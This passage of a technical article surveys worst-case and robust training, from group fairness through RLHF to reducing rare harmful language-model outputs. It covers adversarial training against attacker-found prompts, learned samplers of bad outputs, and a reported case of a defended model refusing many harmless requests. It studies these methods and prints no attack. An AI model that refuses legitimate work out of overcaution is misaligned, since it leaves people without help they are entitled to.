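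The best settings also gave the smallest group no formal protection. That group made up about 0.8% of CelebA, so in theory α should be 0.008, but DORO's worst-group accuracy peaked at α = 0.25. With α = 0.2, the best ε was 0.005. Raising ε further eventually lowered worst-group accuracy, and with any ε above 0.008, DORO could discard the entire group.

### Wrong labels and hidden minorities

Group DRO is less vulnerable to outliers because a few wrong outcomes barely change a large group's average loss. But the group labels can be wrong. If 20% of minority users in the invented service are labelled as majority and 5% of majority users are labelled as minority, the labelled minority consists of 400 minority users and 475 majority users.

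With average-loss training, this labelled group has an error rate of about 20%, compared with 40% for the true minority. The adversary will still pick the right group, but more than half of the extra weight will go to majority users. Labels that are right for 95% of the majority can therefore still identify a small minority poorly.

The measured error rate of 20% may guarantee little about the true group. For losses between 0 and 1, a group's true loss exceeds the labelled group's loss by at most the total variation distance between the two groups, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event between them. If the mislabelling is random, that distance could be as high as 0.54 here, so the bound would allow a true error rate of 74%.

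The damage can be smaller in practice, as it was in the earlier experiments that used lipstick as a proxy for gender or used estimated groups. But those substitutes contained a lot of information about the true groups.

A minority that the labels leave out altogether can end up worse off. Suppose another invented service has labels only for region, and a linguistic minority of 450 people lives in the south:

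| Users | Error with average-loss training | Error with worst-case training |
|---|---|---|
| North (1,000) | 20% | 10% |
| South, everyone (9,000) | 4.85% | 7.75% |
| South, linguistic minority (450) | 40% | 60% |
| South, everyone else (8,550) | 3% | 5% |

The worst labelled group's error rate has halved, but the people who were worst off to begin with now get wrong predictions 60% of the time. The objective doesn't prevent this because the south doesn't become the worst group until its average error rate reaches 10%. The minority is 5% of the south, so all its members could get wrong predictions without pushing the average that high.

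If the minority is instead spread evenly across the regions, it makes up the same share of every mixture of them, so the adversary can't raise the minority's weight.

Labeling every combination of attributes would reveal more of these groups, but many would soon have too little data. A Stanford hospital dataset of 212,140 patients includes 8,189 Black patients, about 163 of whom died in hospital. A test set with a quarter of the data would contain about 41 of those deaths. Dividing these patients by sex and six age bands would leave an average of three or four deaths per group, too few to show which group the model serves worst.

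### Whether patient groups gain

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used that dataset and two intensive care databases to find out whether patients benefit in practice. Their models predicted deaths in hospital, stays of a week or more, and readmissions within 30 days. They grouped patients by age, sex, or race and ethnicity, and compared ordinary training on everyone's data with four alternatives:

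- a separate model for each group
- equal sampling of the groups
- choosing settings by worst-group performance
- five versions of group DRO

The alternatives rarely did better than ordinary training for any group. For deaths in the Stanford data, the ordinary model had an AUC of 0.83. Equal sampling improved calibration for Black patients, meaning their predicted risks were closer to the actual death rates. Group DRO's only improvement was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. When patients were grouped by age, group DRO made predictions worse for other patients, especially younger ones.

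The choice of loss may explain part of this. About 4.1% of the oldest patients died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that assigned each patient their group's death rate would have a logarithmic loss of about 0.17 for the oldest group and 0.04 for the younger one. An adversary that maximizes loss will therefore tend to choose the oldest patients because more of them die, whether or not the model could predict their deaths any better.

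Pfohl and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the death rate, which resembles using regret. When they grouped patients by age, this version of group DRO did the least damage, and a version that chose groups by their AUC did the most.

The comparison slightly favours ordinary training, because group DRO used the network size and learning rate that worked best for ordinary training. The estimates for small groups were also imprecise. For Black patients, the 95% confidence interval for the ordinary model's AUC ran from 0.77 to 0.87, so the study could have missed a moderate gain.

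Still, the results fit a simple explanation. On Waterbirds, the model does poorly on a rare group because it relies on the image background, which is misleading for that group. If the same signs of illness predict death in every patient group, there is little tradeoff between accuracy on one group and accuracy on another, and a small group benefits from the other groups' data. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that further improving predictions for a particular group may require more data from that group, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict.

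### Levelling down

A gap between groups can also close because the better-served group gets worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) calls this levelling down. Its main example is a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among white patients. The designer can first reclassify as high risk some Black patients whose risk is uncertain, which catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms.

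Even when any more false alarms would be unacceptable, the detection rate may still be lower for Black patients than for white patients. A method that requires equal detection rates can then close the gap by reclassifying some white patients as low risk, which leaves more white patients with undetected cancer and benefits no Black patient.

This happens because many fairness methods maximize accuracy while requiring groups to be equal on some measure. Changing the least certain predictions reduces accuracy the least, so the most accurate way to equalize two groups is usually to raise the measure for one and lower it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. Reports that give only the size of the gap between groups don't show this pattern.

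They criticise equality constraints, but a weaker version of the objection applies to worst-case training. Suppose one model has error rates of 12% for the minority and 3% for the majority, and another has 12% for both. Only the second satisfies an equality constraint. Worst-case training rates the two models equally, since the highest error rate in each is 12%. Its objective doesn't reward harming the majority for the sake of equality, but it doesn't penalise that harm either until the majority becomes the worst-off group.

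A tie-breaking rule fixes this. Among the models with the lowest worst-group loss, the designer can choose a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other available model is better for one group without being worse for another. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026) cites earlier work that defines minimax fairness this way. The rule would select the first of the two models above.

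Pareto efficiency rules out harming one group without helping another, but it allows trades like the one in the invented service, where the majority's error rate doubled. That trade is necessary only if one model has to serve everyone in the same way. If the service knows each user's group and may lawfully use that information, it can apply the average-loss model to the majority and the worst-case model to the minority. This gives 285 + 60 = 345 errors, fewer than either model makes alone.

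If the service can't do this, it could still insist that nobody loses:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)\quad\text{such that } L_g(\theta)\le L_g(\theta_{\text{avg}})\text{ for every group } g$$

where $L_g$ is the expected loss of group *g* and $\theta_{\text{avg}}$ is the average-loss model. A solution always exists, because the average-loss model itself satisfies the condition. Such a rule is harmless in the sense that no group's expected loss rises, although the designer has to estimate those losses from data and may get small groups wrong. It also gives the majority a veto. In the invented service, the rule would reject the worst-case model, and the minority's error rate would stay at 40% unless some other model could lower it for free.

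Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer to set a minimum standard for every group, an approach they call levelling up. A hospital might require the system to detect at least 85% of cancers in each group, then choose the most accurate model that does so. Worst-case training, by contrast, keeps reducing performance for the majority to achieve ever smaller gains for the worst-off group. A minimum standard ends this tradeoff once every group meets it, but someone has to choose the standard, and the available models may all fall short of it.

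### Language models and people who disagree

The groups in the earlier examples wanted the same thing, a correct prediction. People who judge a language model's answers may want different things. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted reward. The usual reward model assumes that

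$$\Pr(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers.

Suppose 80% of annotators always prefer a detailed answer and 20% always prefer a short one. The reward model fits this with a reward difference of log 4. Training then maximizes reward minus β times the divergence from the original model, which multiplies the odds of the detailed answer by $4^{1/\beta}$. With β = 0.1, that is $4^{10}$, or about a million. If both answers were equally likely at first, the 20% of annotators who prefer the short answer would almost never get it after training.

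*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy that learns several reward models from annotators whose groups are unknown. The algorithm assigns each annotator to the reward model that best explains their choices, refits the models, and repeats. The language model then trains at each step on the reward of whichever group is currently worst off.

GPT-4 simulated the annotators in these tests. When the two groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group was ten times as large, accuracy for the second fell to 42%, worse than guessing. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model over the original 7-billion-parameter one. Each cell gives the result for the first group, then for the second, which is the minority in the last column.

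| Pair of groups | MaxMin | Single reward, equal groups | Single reward, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin did better for both groups in every pair, so there is no sign of levelling down. But its training data apparently had equal numbers from each group, which makes the middle column the fairer comparison. Against that column, the second group gains 8, 2 and 3 points. With only 50 test prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so these gains could easily be due to chance.

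Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the group DRO algorithm directly to preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved accuracy for the worst-off country and narrowed the differences between countries. Egypt and Japan apparently started out worst, even though they had more data than India or China, so giving small groups more weight would not have prioritized them.

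The model's input also included the country each question was about, so it could learn different answers for different countries instead of one compromise answer for all of them. Ramesh and colleagues warn that their method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn, and that it may lower average performance. In their simulations, simple weighting by group size performed nearly as well as their method when the groups differed only in size.

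More recent work tries to soften the worst-case objective or avoid the compromise. *APPA* (2026) argues that training only on the worst-off group discards everyone else's rewards and can stall once that group improves. Its method gives every group some weight, with more for groups that have done badly so far, and returns to a plain average when rewards are nearly equal. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also traces the harm to minorities to averaging, and recommends keeping different preferences separate while learning rewards. Its experiments used controlled data and didn't include training a language model.

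In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let the model vary its answers between users based on information from their accounts. In their simplest example, half of the users value only answer A and the other half value only answer B. Any fixed rule for choosing an answer satisfies half of the users on average, while a rule that depends on the user's group satisfies all of them.

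Their algorithm handles overlapping groups, where a separate model for each group wouldn't work because one person can belong to several. It guarantees each group a result close to what its own best fixed answer would give, up to a factor that depends on how people choose. If utilities lie between 0 and 1 and people choose A over B with a probability that depends on β times the difference in utility, the factor approaches

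$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^\beta+1}{e^\beta-1}$$

as data accumulate. This is about 1.3 for β = 2 and 5 for β = 10. The guarantee weakens as choices become more consistent, because consistent choices show which answer people prefer but not how strongly. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, the factor approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. For the worst-off group, the best fixed choice was 1.08 times as good as the algorithm's choices and 1.28 times as good as those of a method that ignored groups. Every group did better with the algorithm. This is encouraging, but choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing answers. The error also still depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so the designer needs ten times as many comparisons in total to reach the same precision for a group with 1% of users as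 for one with 10%.

Collecting that data selectively would cost less. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) assumes a limited budget for feedback and chooses whose feedback to buy, giving extra weight to groups the designer wants to prioritize. A separate setting controls how strongly the method favours the worst off. At extreme values, the method follows the max-min rule, and the designer's priorities no longer affect the choice.

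Reported gains for the worst-off group can also be due to chance. Marchenko and Somov studied this for prompts, which change a language model's instructions without training it, but research on training often uses the same measure. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points. Picking the best of 36 equally good prompts would produce an average gain of 2.7 points by chance.

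The worst-group score can also hide real improvements. In a test of detecting toxic comments in six languages, one prompt raised accuracy in Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points, which was not statistically significant. In all, four optimized prompts tested on Gemma 3 12B significantly helped the group that had started out worst. When Marchenko and Somov tried these prompts on two other language models, none of the gains held up, and two of the prompts significantly hurt the same group on at least one of those models.

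## Whether worst-case training reduces harmful outputs from language models

The methods described so far could use group labels, or at least assume a minimum group size. Neither may be possible for a language model's most harmful outputs, which could make up one answer in 100,000 and come from prompts that have little in common besides eliciting harmful answers.

Researchers use "worst case" in three senses here. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the harm that answer *y* to prompt *x* would do. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so let $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ be the distribution of its answers to *x*.

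Worst-case training over prompts reweights the training prompts, and judges each prompt by its average answer:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right]$$

Worst-case training over outputs keeps the prompts as they are and looks at the worst fraction α of the answers to each:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\left(h(x,Y)\right)\right],\qquad Y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$$

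Adversarial training searches a space $\mathcal{X}$ of possible prompts, most of which are not in the training set:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{x\in\mathcal{X}}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[h(x,y)\right]$$

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose each answer scores 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Model A always gives a harmful answer to one training prompt in 100 and never to the others. Model B gives a harmful answer to each prompt 1% of the time. Model C is harmless on every training prompt but always gives a harmful answer to at least one prompt outside the training set.

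| Model | Average harm in training | Worst 1% of prompts | Worst 1% of answers to each prompt | Worst prompt anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| B | 1% | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The duality between tail averages and reweighting applies to both the prompt and output objectives, because each reweights a distribution that training can sample from. For outputs, that distribution is the model's own and changes with every update, so the duality holds only for the current model.

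The duality doesn't apply to the prompt search, because reweighting can't give any probability to a prompt missing from the training set. This is why model C looks perfect on the first three measures. The worst prompt a search finds gives only a lower bound on the worst harm in $\mathcal{X}$, whereas the duality gives an upper bound over the ambiguity set. A designer can add the discovered prompts to the training data and reweight them like any others, but that doesn't help with prompts the search missed.

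### Reweighting prompts and parts of answers

Recent work has applied *f*-divergence balls, Wasserstein balls and group mixtures to language models, but mostly to make them more accurate. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, trained models on about 14,000 mathematics problems. Their algorithm groups the problems by difficulty, which it measures by how often at least one of eight answers is right. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of these groups, and the groups change as the model improves.

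The adversary weights each bin by an exponential function of its recent average loss. This amounts to replacing the largest bin loss with a smoother quantity:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\log\sum_{b=1}^{B}e^{\eta L_b},$$

which is never below the largest loss $L_b$ and exceeds it by at most (log *B*)/η. With ten bins and η = 10, the excess is at most 0.23.

A second version keeps the weights unchanged and varies how many answers the model samples for each problem, with the average held at four. Sampling noise is lowest when the number of answers per problem in each bin is proportional to the square root of that bin's variance. For example, if two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, they should get two and six answers per problem. The noise is then 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 9/6 = 1.0, compared with 1.25 if both get four.

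Both versions raised accuracy. In a separate test on competition mathematics, the reweighting raised the worst group's accuracy from 33.9% to 39.6%. But the adversary put much of its weight on bins where the model already succeeded within eight tries 60% to 90% of the time, rather than simply choosing the hardest problems.

One reason to avoid the hardest bin is that this kind of training compares four answers to the same prompt. If all four get the same score, the differences are zero, and a larger weight changes nothing. Rare harm would cause the same problem, because four harmless answers contain no information about the harmful answer that the model gives one time in 1,000.

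Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, reweight parts of answers instead of prompts. They split each sampled answer into segments at points where the model was unsure of the next token, then let an adversary reweight the segments within a KL or chi-square ball. For a chi-square ball of radius ρ, they minimize an upper bound on the worst-case loss: the average segment loss plus √ρ times its standard deviation. The motivation is that a long solution may contain one bad step among many routine ones, and weighting the whole answer would dilute the bad step's influence.

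Their tests included changes of format, language and difficulty, but the gains are hard to attribute to the ambiguity set. They used a chi-square radius of 0.1, so the set includes a complete shift to a distinct group of segments only if that group already makes up at least 91% of the total. Reweighting English solutions also cannot produce Spanish ones. The largest gain came on the problems closest to the training data, and the gains in Spanish were small.

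Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, build on a method that turns reinforcement learning into regression. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores both. Training then changes the answers' log-probabilities so that the difference between the two changes matches a multiple of the difference in reward, with squared error as the loss. Sahu and Wells minimize the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein, KL or chi-square ball around the joint distribution of prompts, answers and rewards.

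The experiments tested shifts in what users want. A small model was trained on a reward that was 10% anger and 90% fear, then tested on every other mix of the two. With ordinary training, the reward fell as the mix moved away from the original, while the chi-square version was the most stable. A larger test used models trained on pairs of objectives and measured them on five, three of them new. The robust versions did better on the new objectives, but none of the five was safety.

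The table gives the main results, using reweighted bins for Panaganti and colleagues and chi-square balls for the other two.

| Work | Model | Test | Ordinary version | Worst-case version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | At least one of eight answers right | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| | Qwen3 4B | Same | 56.3% | 63.7% |
| | Qwen3 8B | Same | 62.0% | 67.6% |
| Jin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | School arithmetic | 73.2% | 78.7% |
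| | | The same problems in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% |
| | | Competition mathematics | 18.0% | 22.4% |
| | | Graduate-level science | 26.3% | 27.3% |
| Sahu and Wells | Llama 1B | Preference pairs from another dataset | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| | Llama 8B | Same | 75.0% | 78.0% |

Panaganti and colleagues report each run at its best checkpoint, which inflates every method's results, and Jin and colleagues trained each model only once. A gain of 4.4 points on 500 competition problems means 22 more problems solved.

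None of these figures measures harm. The first two studies measure accuracy, and Jin and colleagues note that their method has no formal guarantee against safety failures. Sahu and Wells used preference pairs from a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants, but they counted a pair as a win for the model if training had widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one. The model doesn't write anything in this test, so the result doesn't show whether its own answers are harmful.

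### Training on the worst of a model's own answers

Methods that apply CVaR to outputs address harm more directly. RLHF usually maximizes average reward, so many good answers can offset a terrible one. Suppose 999 of model A's 1,000 answers have a reward of 1 and the other has a reward of −50, while all of model B's answers have a reward of 0.9. A has the higher average reward, about 0.95. But the average over the worst 100 answers is 0.49 for A and 0.9 for B, so B scores higher under CVaR with α = 0.1.

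This depends on the reward model scoring the terrible answer low enough. If that answer gets −5 instead of −50, A's worst 100 answers average 0.94, and CVaR also selects A. With α = 0.01, it would select B again.

CVaR adds even less if harm is scored only as 0 or 1. As long as every prompt's harm rate is below α, CVaR is then the harm rate divided by α, as with classifiers, so minimizing it also minimizes average harm. Minimizing output CVaR can therefore lead to a different model only if harm scores are graded or α is smaller than the harm rate.

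Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) described an early version of worst-case training for language models in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*. They trained GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. Training on failures alone gives a model few successes to learn from, so they started with a model already fine-tuned on good text and at first used every answer in each batch. They then gradually discarded the better answers until only the worst fraction remained. They ranked answers to different prompts together, which also gave difficult prompts more weight.

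Risk-averse models reportedly score better than models trained with ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts. However, a continuation can score well for sentiment while contradicting its prompt. In one example, a review called a film awful and its plot stupid, then broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved." This scored 0.69 for sentiment, against −1.50 for the continuation from ordinary RLHF.

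Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train one model for many values of α, so that the operator can set its level of caution after training. Their algorithm uses the threshold formula for CVaR, and a small network predicts the threshold for each prompt and α. They also retrained Chaudhary and colleagues' method at several fixed values of α. These runs give the clearest evidence on whether optimizing for the tail makes a difference.

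The next table shows results for Pythia-70M, a very small model, on prompts covering 19 categories of harm. The scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, with the sign reversed so that higher is safer.

| Training | Average over worst 20% of answers | Average over worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Chaudhary's method, α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Chaudhary's method, α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
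| Adjustable model, set to the α used in the test | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training with α = 0.9 is close to training on the average. Compared with that, training aimed at the worst tenth (α = 0.1) improved the worst fifth of answers by about 2.9 points without lowering the broader average. But on film reviews, the average score over the worst 80% of answers was lower with α = 0.1 (0.79) than with α = 0.9 (0.89), although the results varied a lot between runs.

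This is good evidence that output CVaR can raise the scores a scoring model gives to bad answers, but weaker evidence that it reduces harm, because the same score was used for training and testing. Liu and colleagues therefore also had a larger language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge the answers, though no people rated them. Gemma rated the adjustable model about equal to separately trained ones. But the researchers didn't use it to compare training on the tail with training on nearly the whole distribution, so its ratings can't confirm the main difference in the table.

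The smallest α in the main experiments was 0.1, which selects the worst tenth of answers. This is a reasonable way to reduce common rudeness, but a tenth is a very broad definition of a rare event.

### Why rare failures disappear from training

Suppose one output in 100,000 is harmful. The chance that a batch of 1,024 outputs contains at least one is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{1024}\approx1.0\%,$$

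so the model gets to learn from such a failure about once in 98 batches. In the other 97, an adversary that picks the worst tenth of the batch picks about 102 harmless outputs. A smaller α doesn't help, since the single worst output in those batches is also harmless. If training lowers the rate to one in a million, a harmful output appears about once in 977 batches.

A model with only two possible answers shows how this slows learning. Let the harmful answer have probability *p* and a reward of −1, and the harmless one a reward of 0. Gradient training on average reward changes the log-odds of the harmful answer at a rate proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). Turning that into a change in probability brings in the same factor again, so in suitable units of time

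$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-p^2(1-p)^2.$$

When *p* is small, 1/*p* grows at a nearly constant rate. Going from one failure in 100 to one in 1,000 takes about 900 units of time, and reaching one in 10,000 takes another 9,000. Once *p* is below α, CVaR makes 1/*p* grow 1/α times as fast, but each further tenfold reduction in *p* still takes ten times as long as the one before.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, propose a way around this. They train a second model to produce the first model's bad outputs. Its target is the distribution

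$$\sigma_\theta(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{-\beta r(x,y)},$$

where *r* is the reward and β controls how strongly the target favours low rewards. The factor $\pi_\theta$ keeps the second model focused on bad outputs that the first might really produce. The main model then trains on its own samples to raise average reward, and on samples from the second model to make those outputs less likely.

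If the second model always found the harmful answer in the two-answer example, the log-odds of that answer would fall at a roughly constant rate, so *p* would shrink roughly exponentially. With a fixed β, the rate stays roughly constant only while *p* is large compared with $e^{-\beta}$. With β = 10, for example, an output of probability one in 100,000 would make up about 18% of the target distribution.

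Zhao and colleagues first tested their method on a single prompt with answers of at most two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly and then stalled, while their method kept lowering it. The average reward was almost the same for both.

They then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some ordinary and some written to provoke bad answers. Sampling from a second model takes extra compute, so they gave every method the same total number of samples, and their own made only half as many updates. Their method still achieved a better tradeoff between average reward and bad outputs when bad outputs were already uncommon. It also beat a version, similar to Chaudhary and colleagues' approach, that searched for bad outputs among the main model's own samples.

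Here too, the evidence is based on a reward score. An output counted as bad if it scored below −5 for the smaller model or −7 for the larger. The researchers chose these cutoffs by reading examples, and accepted that the cutoffs would miss some bad outputs. The test for the larger model used only 10,000 answers per training run. Even if none had been bad, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as three in 10,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example above.

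The method may also be least effective on well-trained models, where it is most needed, because they produce so few bad outputs that the second model has little to learn from. Zhao and colleagues expect this problem to worsen at larger scale. When the main model was far from fully trained, the extra updates in ordinary training helped more than the search for bad outputs. The second model is itself a hazard because its purpose is to produce bad outputs.

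### Training on prompts found by search

Adversarial training has the same form as Paul Christiano's proposal for avoiding catastrophes. People or another model search for prompts that lead to harmful answers, and the designer trains the model to respond safely to those prompts.

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to use worst-case training to reach very low failure rates. The team trained a filter to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, and added to its training data the failures that human testers found by deliberately looking for them. They used injuries in stories as a stand-in for severe failures because people could judge them easily.

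The central problem is whether protection extends to kinds of attack that weren't included in training. Tests of many earlier methods couldn't settle this because they used the same family of attacks as the training. *CHASE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model without fixed templates, and trains a defending model on the prompts the attacker finds. The defender resisted a broader range of attacks than one trained on fixed templates, including types it hadn't trained on. This is encouraging evidence that a varied search can teach something more general than a list of known attacks. It doesn't guarantee protection against new attacks, since the tests cover only attacks that somebody thought to try.

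The defender also refused many harmless requests. On a set of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, it answered more than 60% of those in factual categories, but refused more than 70% of those involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories. The categories with high refusal rates resemble the prompts it had trained against. *CHASE* calls this pattern interpretable rather than random, which may make it easier to correct, but until it is corrected, the model could still refuse legitimate requests such as a novelist's for help with a crime scene.

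Whether adversarial training is worth the extra refusals it causes depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage the answers could do. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and adversarial training cuts the share of harmful requests that the model answers from 20% to 2% but makes it refuse an extra 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, 100 are harmful, so the training prevents 18 harmful answers. It also causes about 10,000 unnecessary refusals, or about 556 for each harmful answer prevented. That is too many if the harmful answers are only insults, but well worth accepting if any of them could help someone commit mass murder.

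An objective that counts only harm can't train a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything has a worst-case harm of zero. The designer has to include usefulness in the objective or set a limit on unnecessary refusals. Testing the model separately on harmful and harmless requests then shows whether it has learned to tell them apart.

*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but the test doesn't show what the model would do if an unsafe answer had already begun. The paper therefore examines whether adversarial training can teach a model to correct itself partway through an answer. This skill differs from recognizing a suspicious prompt and is useful for failures that no search has found.

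### What remains unmeasured

None of these experiments measured severe harms after a real change in how people use a model. Experiments on the prompt methods measured accuracy or reward, and those on the output methods used scores for sentiment, toxicity or harmfulness, mostly on new prompts from the same sources as the training data. A toxicity score can also miss the worst cases, because a polite answer that recommends a fatal dose of a drug contains nothing offensive. The models in the output studies had between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, which may fail less often and in different ways.

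A better test would fine-tune five copies of one capable model, each with a different method: average reward, reweighted prompts, output CVaR, a learned sampler of bad outputs, and adversarial training. Each method would get the same computing budget and number of tuning trials. The researchers would then freeze the models and, with users' consent, replay requests from later real use, so that no user would receive an untested answer.

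The requests should come from several kinds of change. The same users might ask more medical questions than before, the service might open in a country whose language was rare in training, or it might begin to send emails and make purchases for its users. These actions would have to run in a simulation, where the agent might behave differently. Experts who didn't know which model had produced an answer would grade how harmful it was on a scale fixed in advance. They would also grade refusals of harmless requests and the usefulness of ordinary answers.

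Such a test would need about 4.7 million answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in severe failures from one in 100,000 to one in 200,000. Experts can't read that many, so an automatic filter would have to select the suspicious ones. But checking the filter is just as hard, because if experts read 10,000 answers that it had passed and found no severe failures, the rate among passed answers could still be three in 10,000.

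Learned samplers could reduce the number of answers needed. If a second model *q* produces bad outputs more often than the tested model, an expert can grade its outputs and weight each one by how much less likely the tested model is to produce it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[h(x,y)\right]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,h(x,y)\right]$$

Suppose *q* gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and each of those answers is 10,000 times less likely under the tested model. The tested model's harm rate is then one in 100,000, and researchers could estimate it from 1,000 of *q*'s answers, about 100 of which would be harmful. The equation requires *q* to be able to produce every harmful output that the tested model can. Any kind of harmful output that *q* never produces is counted as zero, so the estimate can be far too low without any sign of a problem. The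 researchers would need both this estimate and the large random sample, at least until they had seen the two agree on several models.

Comparing results across kinds of deployment change would be most informative. If reweighting prompts prevents severe failures when medical questions become more common but not when the service opens in a new language, its benefit comes from the ambiguity set. If adversarial training also helps in the new language, with few added refusals, then what the model learned from the search for failures carries over to conditions the search never covered.
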